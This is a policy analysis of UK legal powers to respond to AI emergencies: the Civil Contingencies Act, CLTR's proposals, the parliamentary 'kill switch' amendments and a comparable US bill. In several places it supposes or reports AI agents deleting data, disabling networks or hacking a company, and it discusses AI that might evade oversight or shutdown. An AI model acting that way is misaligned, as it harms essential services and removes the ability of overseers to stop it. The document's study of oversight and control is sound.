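Stealing the weights of a powerful model would not automatically be an emergency, because the developer would still have its own copy and the theft itself would not disrupt essential services such as the water supply. Ministers would have to show what the thieves were likely to do. If a criminal group that had attacked hospitals before stole a model that was good at breaking into hospital systems, the theft would plainly threaten health services. If a foreign state took the model to study how it worked, the loss could be very serious for the UK, but it would be hard to connect to any of the harms on the list, and espionage does not count as war or terrorism.

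In the criminal case, ministers could order British hosting companies to delete the file and order the developer to tell hospitals which weaknesses the model was likely to exploit. The second order would probably do more good, because thieves can copy the file abroad within hours, beyond the reach of British regulations, while a hospital that has repaired its software is safer wherever the attack comes from.

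### Damage to national security with no attacker

The clearest gap in the definition concerns national security. A threat to national security counts only if it comes from war or terrorism, and the Terrorism Act 2000 defines terrorism partly by its purpose, which must be to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. An AI agent that threatened national security while trying to tidy up a database would have no such purpose, so the threat would not meet this part of the definition.

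If the agent worked for a defence contractor and deleted years of recordings that the navy uses to identify hostile submarines, the country would be less safe, but nobody would be hurt and every public service would still be working. Ministers would probably struggle to call this an emergency under Part 2. They would have a stronger case if the agent had disabled a military communications network, because the Act lists disruption to communications as a harm to human welfare and does not limit this to public networks. Even then, they would have to show that people's welfare was at serious risk.

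The gap is narrower in practice. Ministers can switch off the government's own computers without emergency regulations, and a defence contractor that wants more government contracts will usually comply with their requests. Ministers would need Part 2 mainly when the agent was running on the equipment of a company that refused to help.

Ministers could also reduce the gap in advance without a new Act. Under section 19, a Secretary of State can add to the supplies, systems, facilities and services whose disruption counts as damage to human welfare, if both Houses approve a draft order. They could add data centres, for example, or the computer systems that support national defence. This would cover the deleted recordings if their loss disrupted one of those systems, but not an agent that copied secret files and left everything running. The wording also suggests that an added system would count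 only once disruption had begun, so the change would not help ministers act early.

### Why ministers have never used Part 2

The government usually has a more specific law than the Civil Contingencies Act, and officials already know how to use it. According to the Cabinet Office, such laws are also preferable because Parliament has already checked that their powers are proportionate.

Covid-19 is the best-documented case. On 5 February 2020 COBR, the committee that runs the government's response to a crisis, decided to prepare an emergency bill. Officials could build on a draft bill for pandemic influenza that they had worked on after an exercise in 2016. Ministers made the first coronavirus regulations on 10 February, under public health law.

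The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reports that when COBR considered Part 2 on 2 March, Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, wanted to use it. Officials advised against it, partly because a court might strike the regulations down if it decided there had been time to legislate. They also worried that being the first government to use such extreme powers would, in the words of the Prime Minister's briefing, "undoubtedly signal lack of grip". COBR chose the bill, which passed through both Houses in three sitting days and became law on 25 March.

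Matt Hancock, then Health Secretary, gave the Inquiry two further reasons. He said the Act could be legally binding only for "unforeseen" events, and that its powers lasted only 30 days when any lockdown was likely to last longer. Neither is entirely convincing. The conditions in Part 2 do not require the emergency to be unforeseen, although ministers who saw it coming may find it harder to prove urgency. Ministers could also have renewed the regulations each month with Parliament's approval.

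Having to renew regulations under the Act would have inconvenienced ministers but given Parliament more control. Under the public health laws, urgent regulations could stay in force for 28 days before MPs voted, and MPs could not amend them. Moosavian, a law lecturer at the University of Leeds, argued that the Civil Contingencies Act was the emergency law best suited to Covid-19, and that the government's reasons for neglecting it "should not be tolerated".

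Others were glad that ministers had not used Part 2. Health is devolved, but under Part 2 the UK government would have made the rules for everyone after consulting the devolved governments, or without consulting them if the situation was urgent enough. Nicola Sturgeon, then First Minister of Scotland, told the Inquiry that this would have prevented her government from responding flexibly to a virus that spread at different rates in different places. The objection is weaker for AI. If a fault in shared software locks doctors out of patient records in Glasgow and Cardiff at the same time, different rules in each city would achieve little.

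Most of the other reasons for avoiding Part 2 in 2020 would also not apply to a sudden AI emergency. Ministers would have no equivalent of the public health laws and, as far as anyone has disclosed, no draft bill. They might also have hours instead of weeks to act. Michael Gove, a Cabinet Office minister during the pandemic, told the Inquiry that the Act was meant for events such as "a terrorist attack which paralyses national infrastructure". An AI agent that stopped card payments and blocked access to hospital records would have much the same effect. Ministers would still fear looking out of control, however, and could lose valuable time waiting to see whether the company could solve the problem itself.

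### Part 2 as a temporary measure

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the government consider using Part 2 as an interim framework, to provide powers in the first weeks of an emergency while Parliament passes a more specific law. The Inquiry did not decide whether Part 2 would have been the better choice in 2020, but it said Parliament could have examined the Coronavirus Bill in more detail if ministers had used Part 2 this way that March. The government agreed to consider the idea for pandemics and "other whole-of-system crises" in its review of the Act, due in Parliament by March 2027.

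The idea suits AI quite well. In the log-in system example, regulations made on 1 February could keep the data centre's machines disconnected until 2 March. Parliament would have four weeks to decide what the permanent rules should be, far longer than it spent on the Coronavirus Bill.

Four weeks might still be too short to write a good law from scratch. The Coronavirus Act had years of preparation behind it, and MPs were debating the bill on the day the Prime Minister announced a lockdown, yet it contained no specific power to order one. Ministers used the 1984 public health law instead. If an AI bill left out something equally important, they could fall back only on another month of emergency regulations.

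The Independent Commission on UK Public Health Emergency Powers concluded in its 2024 report, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published among its evidence, that Part 2 of the Act was not generally suitable for health emergencies. It preferred framework laws that Parliament had designed beforehand and could add to in a crisis. Such laws already existed for health, but a commission that reached the same conclusion about AI emergencies would have to ask Parliament for a new one.

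### Is the Act broad enough already?

Ministers have tended to defend the Act as it is. When asked whether it was adequate for cyber attacks, Jarvis (2025), in *Cybercrime*, replied that it was deliberately broad. A Cabinet Office review in 2022 had found it "fit for purpose as an option of last resort". There are good reasons for this view. Parliament could not have predicted AI agents in 2004, but the powers it passed would let ministers disconnect one from a British data centre. A law written for the agents of 2026 might be less suited to those of 2030.

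Critics of this approach say that powers improvised in a crisis come too late. On the Monday morning in the example, officials would have to draft regulations, persuade lawyers that they met the tests and explain them to companies that had never seen them, while hospitals cancelled operations. Rushed regulations caused problems during the pandemic. Police chiefs once received new rules 16 minutes before they came into force. Ministers amended the English regulations on international travel 57 times, and prosecutors charged some people under versions that no longer applied. Officials knew the public health law behind those regulations well, but they have never used Part 2.

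Parliament has more control over emergency regulations than it had over most of the Covid-19 rules, so the critics' other complaint, that improvised powers lack safeguards, is only half right. The missing safeguards are the practical ones that a company would care about. Ministers can take property without compensation, and they are allowed but not required to set up a tribunal to hear appeals. A purpose-built power could settle such questions in advance, and there have been several proposals for one, including Labour MP *Alex Sobel's amendment* to the Bill.

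The government's own advice strengthens the critics' case. The Cabinet Office tells emergency planners at every level not to assume that Part 2 powers will be available. Planners who follow that advice cannot rely on Part 2 for an AI emergency, and the UK has no AI-specific law to use instead. The Cabinet Office prefers specific laws because Parliament has checked them and people know how to use them, which are also good reasons to have one for AI.

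Ministers could meet part of this criticism without legislation by drafting AI regulations now and rehearsing their use. For example, they could ask a data centre operator how long it would take to find and disconnect one customer's machines, and revise the draft if the answer was too long, such as two days. Having a draft ready would not stop ministers from using Part 2, because its tests concern the emergency and the other laws available, not prior preparation. Drafting would also show them which orders they could not make, while there was still time to ask Parliament for the power.

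## Proposals for new emergency powers over AI companies

CLTR's report *Preparing for AI security incidents* proposed giving ministers emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. Many of its 34 proposals were meant for the AI bill that the Labour government had promised, but ministers had still not introduced one by early December 2026. Whittaker's summary dates the report to 25 September 2025, while CLTR's publications page, as copied by Longterm Wiki, gives 30 September. According to TIME, CLTR timed the report for Labour's annual conference.

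### A framework borrowed from biological security

CLTR modelled its framework on the UK's approach to biological security, as Whittaker explains. The government's Biological Security Strategy of 2023 covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks in a single plan. That suits AI, because officials dealing with a misbehaving agent may not know at first whether anybody meant harm. The framework has four objectives:

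- anticipation: the government gets information about threats from frontier AI, so that it can assess risks and write scenarios;
- prevention: government and companies manage the known threats in a proportionate way;
- preparation: officials regularly test how ready the whole of society is, with leading AI companies taking part;
- response: ministers have strong legal powers to make AI companies act quickly in an acute incident.

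CLTR has since begun some of the anticipation work itself. In February 2026 it described a prototype "Loss of Control Observatory" for detecting real incidents of worrying autonomous behaviour. Outside researchers will still miss many of the incidents that companies do not disclose.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it or switch it off for every user, which gives the government an option it lacks with a virus. This is why CLTR's plan for the response relies heavily on giving orders to companies. Open-weight models are more like a virus, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

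CLTR also wants the government to publish a national AI Security Strategy, like the biological one, so that somebody is accountable for the whole range of AI risks. A strategy would be quicker to produce than a law, but it could easily be too general to help in an emergency. Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* describes a more practical plan. Before the Second World War, every British department had manuals for the transition to war, with checklists, staffing rosters and step-by-step instructions. The government stopped maintaining this "War Book" in 2004. If an AI strategy were that detailed, a duty officer would know whom to call at an AI company and what to ask for.

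### Does the government lack the powers?

CLTR's central claim is that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". Taken literally, this is too strong, since emergency regulations under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act could let ministers disconnect an AI agent from a British data centre. Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, argued more carefully to TIME that relying on "20- or 50 year-old legislation" that nobody intended for AI was unlikely to be the best approach. The Civil Contingencies Act was then 21 years old and the Energy Act 49. Shaffer Shane added that ministers might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything".

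On this view, the problem is as much practical as legal. A minister might have the authority to give an order but no contact at the company, no agreed way to carry it out and only a few hours to arrange both. CLTR also called the current safeguards "imperfect and fragile" because they depend heavily on voluntary commitments from AI companies. In autumn 2026, ministers had to spend weeks preserving AISI's access to new models, which supports that description.

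### Obtaining information from AI companies

Suppose malware is spreading through a dozen British hospitals and changes each time a hospital blocks it. Investigators suspect the attackers are rewriting the code with an American company's AI model, through its ordinary online service. The company could search its records for the accounts responsible and see which hospitals they had asked about, but British officials could not.

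CLTR wants the government to be able to compel companies to share such information in an emergency. Parliament would need to define the trigger carefully, because officials may need the information to find out whether there is an emergency. Under Part 2, ministers would have to establish that there was an emergency before demanding the records. A purpose-built law could set a lower trigger for demanding information than for issuing orders, such as reasonable grounds to suspect that a model was contributing to a serious incident. A senior official could then make the demand without waiting for a minister, because an unnecessary request for records does much less damage than an unnecessary shutdown.

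A power to demand information from an AI company could still do some damage, because the company's records include private conversations with people who have nothing to do with the attack, and its technical documents would be valuable to rivals. Sensible safeguards would limit each demand to material relevant to the incident and stop officials from using that material for anything else.

The amendment the government tabled in October 2026 might not help here. Its inspection powers apply to a developer when an essential service depends on the developer's model. In this example, the attackers use the model, but the hospitals might not.

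### Directing what companies do

Once the company had found the accounts, ministers might want it to suspend them, preserve the records and warn the hospitals most likely to be next. Many companies would do this without an order. The power would matter if a company disagreed about the danger, or feared that customers would sue if it closed their accounts by mistake. The law could protect companies that obeyed from such lawsuits, which would help even willing companies act faster.

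Ministers could also give the wrong order. If they told the company to close every suspicious account at once, the attackers would know they had been found, and might switch to another model before investigators had identified their next target. It would usually be safer for ministers to specify the result and leave the method to the company's engineers, with AISI checking the plan. Because a direction can cost a company money and disrupt innocent customers, a minister should sign it, and it should expire within days unless the minister renews it and gives reasons.

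Emergency regulations under Part 2 could contain the same directions, but ministers could not use them to make companies prepare in normal times. A permanent law could require developers to name a contact the government can reach at any hour, and to take part in the exercises that CLTR wants officials to run.

### Restricting access to a model

This would be the most drastic of the three powers, and CLTR would allow it only where necessary. In its milder forms, a developer might block one kind of request, or withdraw a new model from the public while hospitals and banks kept using it. At its most severe, ministers could make a model unavailable to everyone in the UK.

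A national block would be a poor response to the hospital attack. It would not affect attackers abroad, and those in Britain could disguise their location. British security teams would lose a tool they might be using to repair the hospitals' software. Only the company could cut the attackers off worldwide, and a British order might not oblige it to. A national block makes more sense when the model itself is the problem. If a new version started deleting the files of companies that use it, for example, a block would protect users in the UK. A block would do little against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

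The trigger should therefore be serious harm, or an imminent threat of it, that milder directions would not prevent. A Secretary of State would be the natural person to decide, with a vote in Parliament soon afterwards and a quick way to challenge the order in court. The order would also need exemptions, since some essential services might fail without the model. Part 2 already provides for the vote, and ministers could write exemptions into emergency regulations, but they would have to find out during the emergency which services needed them. Under a standing law, regulators could collect that information in advance.

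### What a purpose-built power contains

Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 is a useful example from telecoms law. It lets the Secretary of State require Ofcom to suspend or restrict a provider's networks or services when there are reasonable grounds to think this necessary for public safety, public health or national security. Ofcom can attach conditions to protect customers, including compensation. It must give the provider a chance to object and propose a remedy, but only after the order has been made. An AI model is not itself a communications network or service, so ministers could not simply use section 132 against its developer.

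In the United States, two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing. The Department of Homeland Security could order these companies to slow, suspend or shut down a model. It would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

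| | Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act | Section 132 of the Communications Act | US AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could receive orders | Almost anyone | Telecoms providers | The largest AI developers |
| Trigger | An emergency that meets the triple lock | A need to protect public safety, health or national security | Catastrophic harm from a deployed model |
| Who decides | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if time is short | A Secretary of State, acting through Ofcom | The Department of Homeland Security |
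| What companies must prepare | Nothing | Nothing under this section | The means to cut off users and shut the model down |

The last row shows the main advantage of the American approach. A company that receives a shutdown order under Part 2 might have no quick way to comply. The US bill would require developers to maintain the ability to stop a model running, cut off users' access and suspend risky accounts, according to Ted Lieu's office in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

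The penalties are also much larger. A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For a company at the bill's revenue threshold, the maximum fine would use up a year's revenue from the model in 25 days. But a company that earned $20 billion a year from a model would take in about $55 million a day, so it would lose less by paying the fine than by switching the model off. A fine set as a share of revenue would avoid this.

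The bill's trigger probably would not have covered the incident that prompted the bill, because the models were in testing and the harm was far from catastrophic. Developers would also have 15 days to report an incident, by which time an emergency might be over.

A purpose-built power does not automatically give Parliament more control. An order under section 132 lasts indefinitely unless it includes an end date, and neither House has to approve it, whereas emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. If Parliament wanted AI powers that were both ready to use and closely supervised, it would have to write supervision requirements into the law.

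### Would American companies obey?

Most of the companies concerned are American, and the UK depends on them. In a Lords debate in January 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *AI Systems*, one peer warned that sensitive departments could no longer credibly switch suppliers, citing a £240 million defence contract awarded that week to Palantir, an American data company. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) describes a wider problem in which the US and China put national advantage ahead of co-operation, while middle powers struggle to close a widening gap in AI capacity.

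Dependence especially weakens the power to restrict access. The more hospitals and banks rely on a model, the more harm a minister would do by blocking it, and the developer would know this. The government has responded by building up British capability. A minister told peers that its Sovereign AI Unit, backed with £500 million, exists to secure the UK's ability to "access, shape and, where necessary, control" critical AI, according to Westminster Brief. But the unit supports start-ups, and Smith points out that the UK has no general-purpose model developer of its own. The unit will therefore not give ministers much influence over an American company in the next crisis.

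There is some evidence that British orders can work. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Lord Black of Brentwood, a Conservative peer who chairs the News Media Association, said Google had announced the day before that it would give publishers more control over the use of their work worldwide. The announcement came after the UK's competition regulator had imposed binding requirements on Google's search business. Google had months to negotiate and wanted to keep its British users, so the case is better evidence for steady regulation than for emergency orders. But it shows that a large American company may prefer complying with British rules to leaving.

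The government could also seek help from abroad. If Congress passed the Kill Switch Act, for instance, a British minister could ask the Department of Homeland Security to use its powers under the Act when a model was causing harm in both countries. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks the UK can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails, but needs the support of the US and China. Chatham House advises governments to prepare now for an AI crisis and work out how to use its aftermath to build international co-ordination.

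### Would the powers deter investment?

Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, said in the June debate that regulation would put the UK at a disadvantage and favour large companies that could afford compliance departments. He also argued that AI companies have a commercial incentive to prioritise safety, citing Anthropic's decision to send its Mythos model to AISI for evaluation. But a company that chooses to have its model tested may still resist an expensive order during a crisis, so emergency powers may still be needed.

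His point about small companies is easier to answer, because a revenue threshold like the American one would exempt start-ups. Emergency powers would also cost companies little in normal times, apart from exercises, incident reports and the upkeep of shutdown systems. TIME contrasted CLTR's approach with the European Union's AI Act, which regulates individual models and has attracted scorn in Silicon Valley and Washington. Shaffer Shane said that planning for emergencies meant accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want".

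In a comment on the government's plans, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience favoured targeted legislation to improve risk assessment and governance for the most capable systems. It also warned that innovation might suffer if businesses did not know what rules to expect. The same reasoning applies to emergency powers. Investors can plan for restrictions on a model if they know when ministers can impose them, for how long and with what right of appeal. Planning is harder if ministers improvise under Part 2.

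### Could ministers misuse them?

A power to restrict AI models would also let a government limit what people can read and ask. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, made this point about American proposals, warning of a system in which one official's decision "can silence entire models". In the UK, a government embarrassed by a chatbot's answers during an election campaign might claim that disinformation had created an emergency.

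A narrow trigger would help, especially one that required physical harm or serious disruption to essential services, and so would independent evidence. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, has proposed making AISI a statutory body, independent of ministers, because a future government could otherwise repurpose it or shut it down overnight. He wanted to protect the testing of AI models, but independence would also let AISI act as a check on emergency powers. If a minister had to publish AISI's advice along with an order, a court could see whether the technical case supported the order. AISI might need to withhold some details at first, such as how to make a model attack a hospital.

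These safeguards would slow ministers down, perhaps by hours. That delay might be too long for requests for information, but it seems reasonable for an order cutting off millions of users.

### What happened to the AI bill

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and it repeated the commitment in the King's Speech that July. In January 2025 the government said it also intended to put AISI on a statutory footing. Ministers were still refining their proposals in March, and promised a public consultation. According to the House of Lords Library, the Guardian reported in June 2025 that ministers had dropped plans for a short bill in that parliamentary session in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next.

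CLTR published its report when the government still seemed to be planning a bill that the report could influence. Two months later, on 3 December 2025, the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs that she was looking at whether particular problems needed new laws, and did not favour a single bill covering everything. In the January 2026 debate, the government promised a "long-term, science-led approach", including preparation for rapid AI progress, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). The 2026 King's Speech did not mention an AI bill. In June, Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, complained that ministers had replaced the original promise with weaker regulation at the point of use.

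The groups that wanted a bill disagreed about what it should do. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* recommended a narrow bill to build the government's capacity, as part of a wider legislative strategy. It pointed out that experts disagreed about which risks were most pressing, and that governments knew less about AI systems than developers did. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted much more, including compulsory testing before release and powers for regulators to intervene when a model posed serious risks.

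The emergency powers CLTR proposes could fit into either kind of bill. The Tony Blair Institute's concern about expertise is a good reason to build up AISI before relying on those powers, because a minister who does not understand a model may give harmful orders about it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposals would let regulators act earlier, perhaps before an emergency began, but Parliament would first have to agree on what counted as safe. A short bill limited to emergency powers would avoid most of that debate.

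Some peers wanted to debate the issues before legislating. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, called for a commission like the Warnock committee on human embryology instead of hurried emergency legislation. That committee started work in 1982, and Parliament passed the resulting Act in 1990. Taking eight years may be reasonable for deciding how society should use AI, but it would leave ministers without emergency powers for a long time.

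Andy Burnham's government has not revived the bill. On 16 July 2026, in an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister told peers that the government would legislate "where we need to" and preferred rules specific to each context. The government's plans included a regulation for growth bill. The minister did not answer when asked whether the new Prime Minister supported this approach.

Rules for each sector could still fail to cover the developer of a model that both hospitals and banks use. Kendall prefers to act in specific areas, and emergency powers could be one of them.

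*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that in October Narayan called frontier AI "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power". But he had already said he would not produce a bill for its own sake. According to Breese, Burnham promised at his party conference to use the G20 presidency to put AI "centre stage" and then develop a "new global code".

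MPs who wanted emergency powers had no AI bill to amend, so they tried to add the powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment that would have let the government close data centres in a catastrophic emergency.

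## Proposed last-resort powers to shut down data centres and AI systems

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, tabled this amendment, new clause 12, to give ministers "last-resort powers", which the press called a "kill switch". He worked on it with ControlAI, which wants to ban superintelligent AI. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists eleven other MPs as sponsors. Seven were Labour, including John McDonnell and Dawn Butler. The others were the Conservatives George Freeman and Sir Desmond Swayne, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, and Iqbal Mohamed, who had also asked about the risk register.

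Sobel told MPs on 2 June that the country had to prepare for two types of national emergency, one involving climate and nature and the other "artificial intelligence and data centres" (Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026)). ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes him telling the Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike". The clause would also have covered more ordinary disasters, such as a cyber attack that cut off a region's electricity, so people could support it without accepting that comparison.

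### What new clause 12 would have done

The clause provided that regulations under the Bill "may" let the Secretary of State direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that data centres used or deployed. It would not have created a shutdown power by itself, so a government that disliked the idea could have let the clause become law and never made the regulations.

If ministers did make them, they could order a shutdown only in an "AI security or operational emergency". The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

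- there was a security or operational compromise of a network or system that the Bill protects;
- an AI system had caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not it was acting autonomously;
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services; significant damage to the UK's security, defence or intelligence capabilities; or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

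The three conditions are easier to meet than the word "catastrophic" suggests. If criminals used a chatbot to write malware that was likely to close several hospitals, a minister could reasonably say that all three were met. The wording on national security would also have narrowed a gap in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act, under which a threat to national security counts as an emergency only if it comes from war or terrorism.

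The test was strict, however, in requiring that something had already gone wrong in a protected system, so ministers could not have used the clause to stop the release of a model that AISI had found to be dangerous. They would have had a better chance under Part 2, which covers emergencies that are about to occur.

Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the Secretary of State would have had to report the reasons to Parliament and try to arrange a debate in each House. Emergency regulations under Part 2 need both Houses' approval to stay in force, but a shutdown order would not have needed approval from either. MPs would have had no vote to stop it, and the clause set no date for it to end.

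The regulations would also have required operators of data centres used to train, deploy or run AI to have shutdown equipment and a secure channel for receiving the minister's instructions, and to hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, operators would have had to report the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. These duties are the most useful part of the clause, because a company that has never practised a shutdown may need hours to work out which machines to turn off.

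But shutdown equipment could create a new danger if a hostile state gained control of it and turned off large British data centres. In UK Parliament's record of the Commons debate on 16 June, one MP said that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. The clause did not require a switch that ministers could operate remotely, and it would be safer not to build one. A minister could instead send a coded message to staff at the site, who would check that it was genuine before turning anything off.

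Failing to carry out these duties would have been an offence, although the clause did not set a penalty. The regulations could let officials close the premises or turn off the systems if they reasonably believed that an operator had committed the offence, was committing it or might be about to. Officials would then have to give the operator written notice and explain its right to go to the High Court. The court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones, or order compensation. Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible of a planned shutdown, but the clause required notice only of action already taken.

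The clause gave operators the right to go to court, and the chance of compensation, if officials had turned off their systems. It did not mention operators that obeyed the minister's direction straight away. Those operators could still have asked for judicial review, but courts rarely award damages in such cases. An operator might therefore have done better financially by waiting for officials to turn off its systems than by obeying the direction.

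One part of the clause would have obliged ministers to report to Parliament every six months on the possible causes of AI emergencies, including AI that could "escape human oversight". ControlAI said this wording defined superintelligence, perhaps for the first time in any law. That is a generous reading, because the phrase appears only in a list of subjects for the reports and would not have restricted research.

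MPs debated Sobel's new clause 12 on 16 June with dozens of other amendments. Sobel said that having data centres in the UK allows the government to regulate them. MPs voted on three other proposals that day but not on his, and the Bill went to the Lords without it.

### Could ministers order a shutdown anyway?

Clause 43, in Part 4 of the Bill, already contained a power for the Secretary of State to direct an organisation regulated under the NIS rules if an actual or threatened compromise of its networks and systems put national security at risk. The direction would have to be necessary and proportionate. The rules would cover large data centres, so ministers could direct their operators.

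On 10 February 2026, a committee of MPs discussed how far such directions could go. David Chadwick, a Liberal Democrat, moved an amendment to let ministers order an organisation to "remove, disable or modify hardware, software or other facilities". He was worried about Chinese espionage, not AI. Narayan replied that the Bill already allowed such orders, since its non-exhaustive list of requirements included "removing, disabling or modifying goods or facilities" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 43*, 2026). Chadwick withdrew the amendment.

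On that reading, ministers could probably order a British data centre to disable the machines running a dangerous AI agent. They might be able to close the whole building if nothing less would protect national security.

Clause 43 covers only threats to national security, and an accident that leaves thousands of people without water may not count as one, however much harm it does. A direction must also concern a threat to the systems of the organisation that receives it. If a customer's AI agent attacked hospitals from a data centre whose own systems were working perfectly, the operator could argue that ministers should direct the hospitals instead. The clause does not require anyone to install shutdown equipment or practise using it.

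Parliament might also not find out about a direction. Narayan said that ministers would lay directions before Parliament unless doing so would harm national security. Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, objected that "the whole thing could be entirely secret" and suggested reporting directions to the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians who can see classified material. He raised the matter again on 24 February, after the minister had written to the committee (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026)).

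Under clause 44, a direction could stop a company from reporting a risk while it fixed the problem. Secrecy makes sense when a spy is hiding in a power company's network and must not learn that anyone has noticed, and Narayan gave a similar reason for the clause. It makes less sense when an AI agent is faulty, because other companies using the same agent would need to know about the fault. Keeping it from them would benefit the agent's developer only by reducing complaints.

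### The August amendments on vendors

The UK Parliament's running list of amendments includes government amendments that Baroness Lloyd of Effra tabled in August 2026 to widen Part 4. One would let ministers give clause 43 directions to organisations outside the NIS rules that carry on essential activities or provide essential goods or services. Another would create "vendor-related directions" for cases where an organisation's use of someone else's product could put national security at risk.

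A vendor-related direction would bind the customer. Ministers could, for example, tell a gas network to stop using an American company's AI agent, to disable it, or not to install it. The vendor could be based anywhere and supply the service from abroad. Ministers would have to consult the customer and the vendor where practicable, unless this would harm national security. They could order either of them to keep the direction secret.

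Before using the power, ministers would have to name the customer, or a category of customers, in regulations that both Houses would normally have to approve in draft. The amendments provide a faster procedure for urgent cases, but it would be better to name the gas networks in advance than to start drafting regulations after gas pressure had begun to fall. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that the proposals were still awaiting debate on 4 September.

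With these changes, ministers could disconnect an AI system from many essential services on national security grounds, but could not make the developer turn it off for everyone else. An online shop or small charity using the same system would have to decide for itself whether to stop, and might not know that the gas network's operator had been told to stop.

### Lord Clement-Jones's version

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, revived Sobel's proposal as an amendment in the Lords, with the support of Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding of Winscombe. He called it a "vital safety net", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, and wanted a democratically accountable way to stop a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure.

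He kept most of Sobel's text but made two important changes. His version applied to any AI system made available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to essential services, even if it was not running in a British data centre. It also placed duties on "AI providers", meaning those who deploy such systems, as well as on data centre operators. Both would need shutdown equipment and a secure channel, and would have to hold exercises.

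The second change set a maximum penalty of two years in prison for failing in these duties. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act allows only three months, which is usually too short for extradition. Two years would normally be long enough, but most extradition treaties also require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Failing to install a shutdown system for the British government is unlikely to be a crime in California.

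The amendment also contained drafting errors. Adding the penalties changed the numbering of the later subsections, but the references to them were not updated, so the passages on written notice and the High Court pointed to the wrong places. These errors would have been easy to correct.

| | New clause 12 | Lord Clement-Jones's amendment | Clause 43, as the government would widen it | Vendor-related directions |
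|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Data centre operators | Data centre operators and AI providers | Regulated organisations and others providing essential goods or services | The same organisations, as customers of the vendor |
| Trigger | An AI-related compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | The same | A risk to national security from a threat to the organisation's systems | A risk to national security from a vendor's product |
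| AI hosted abroad | Probably not covered | Covered if widely used in the UK or by essential services | Only through the organisation in the UK | Only through the customer in the UK |
| Advance preparation | Equipment, secure channels and exercises | The same | None required | None required |

Peers considered the Bill in Grand Committee on 1 and 3 September. They had already passed the place for Lord Clement-Jones's proposal, which was after clause 29, since the list of amendments for the next sitting began at clause 37. Peers do not vote in Grand Committee, and an amendment succeeds there only if nobody objects, so his supporters could not force it into the Bill at that stage.

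Lord Clement-Jones had also proposed letting AISI set safety standards for certain frontier systems and suspend those that did not meet them. This could have stopped a dangerous model before it compromised anything. Baroness Kidron's "red lines" amendment would have gone further, requiring proof that certain AI products could not evade human oversight or shutdown, and AISI's approval before anyone could offer them in the UK. A shutdown power relies on the system stopping when told to, so it would be sensible to test this before an emergency, whether or not Parliament adopted the rest of her proposal.

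### The government's refusal

Ministers first rejected a separate proposal from Sobel, a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI that he was due to present on 8 September. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government did not think a ban was the "right approach" but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security.

Three days later, the Cabinet Office rejected the shutdown power too, saying the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". A spokesperson added that blocking models in the UK "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", according to the BBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The following month, ministers tabled their own amendment on AI incidents in essential services, which would reportedly let them inspect AI systems but not shut them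 down.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI, gave the refusal unexpected support. He said that switching off access to a model would "do little to protect you" and that British people would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". He was thinking of a far greater danger than a faulty agent in a gas network, and the power could still be valuable against such an agent even if it were useless against superintelligence.

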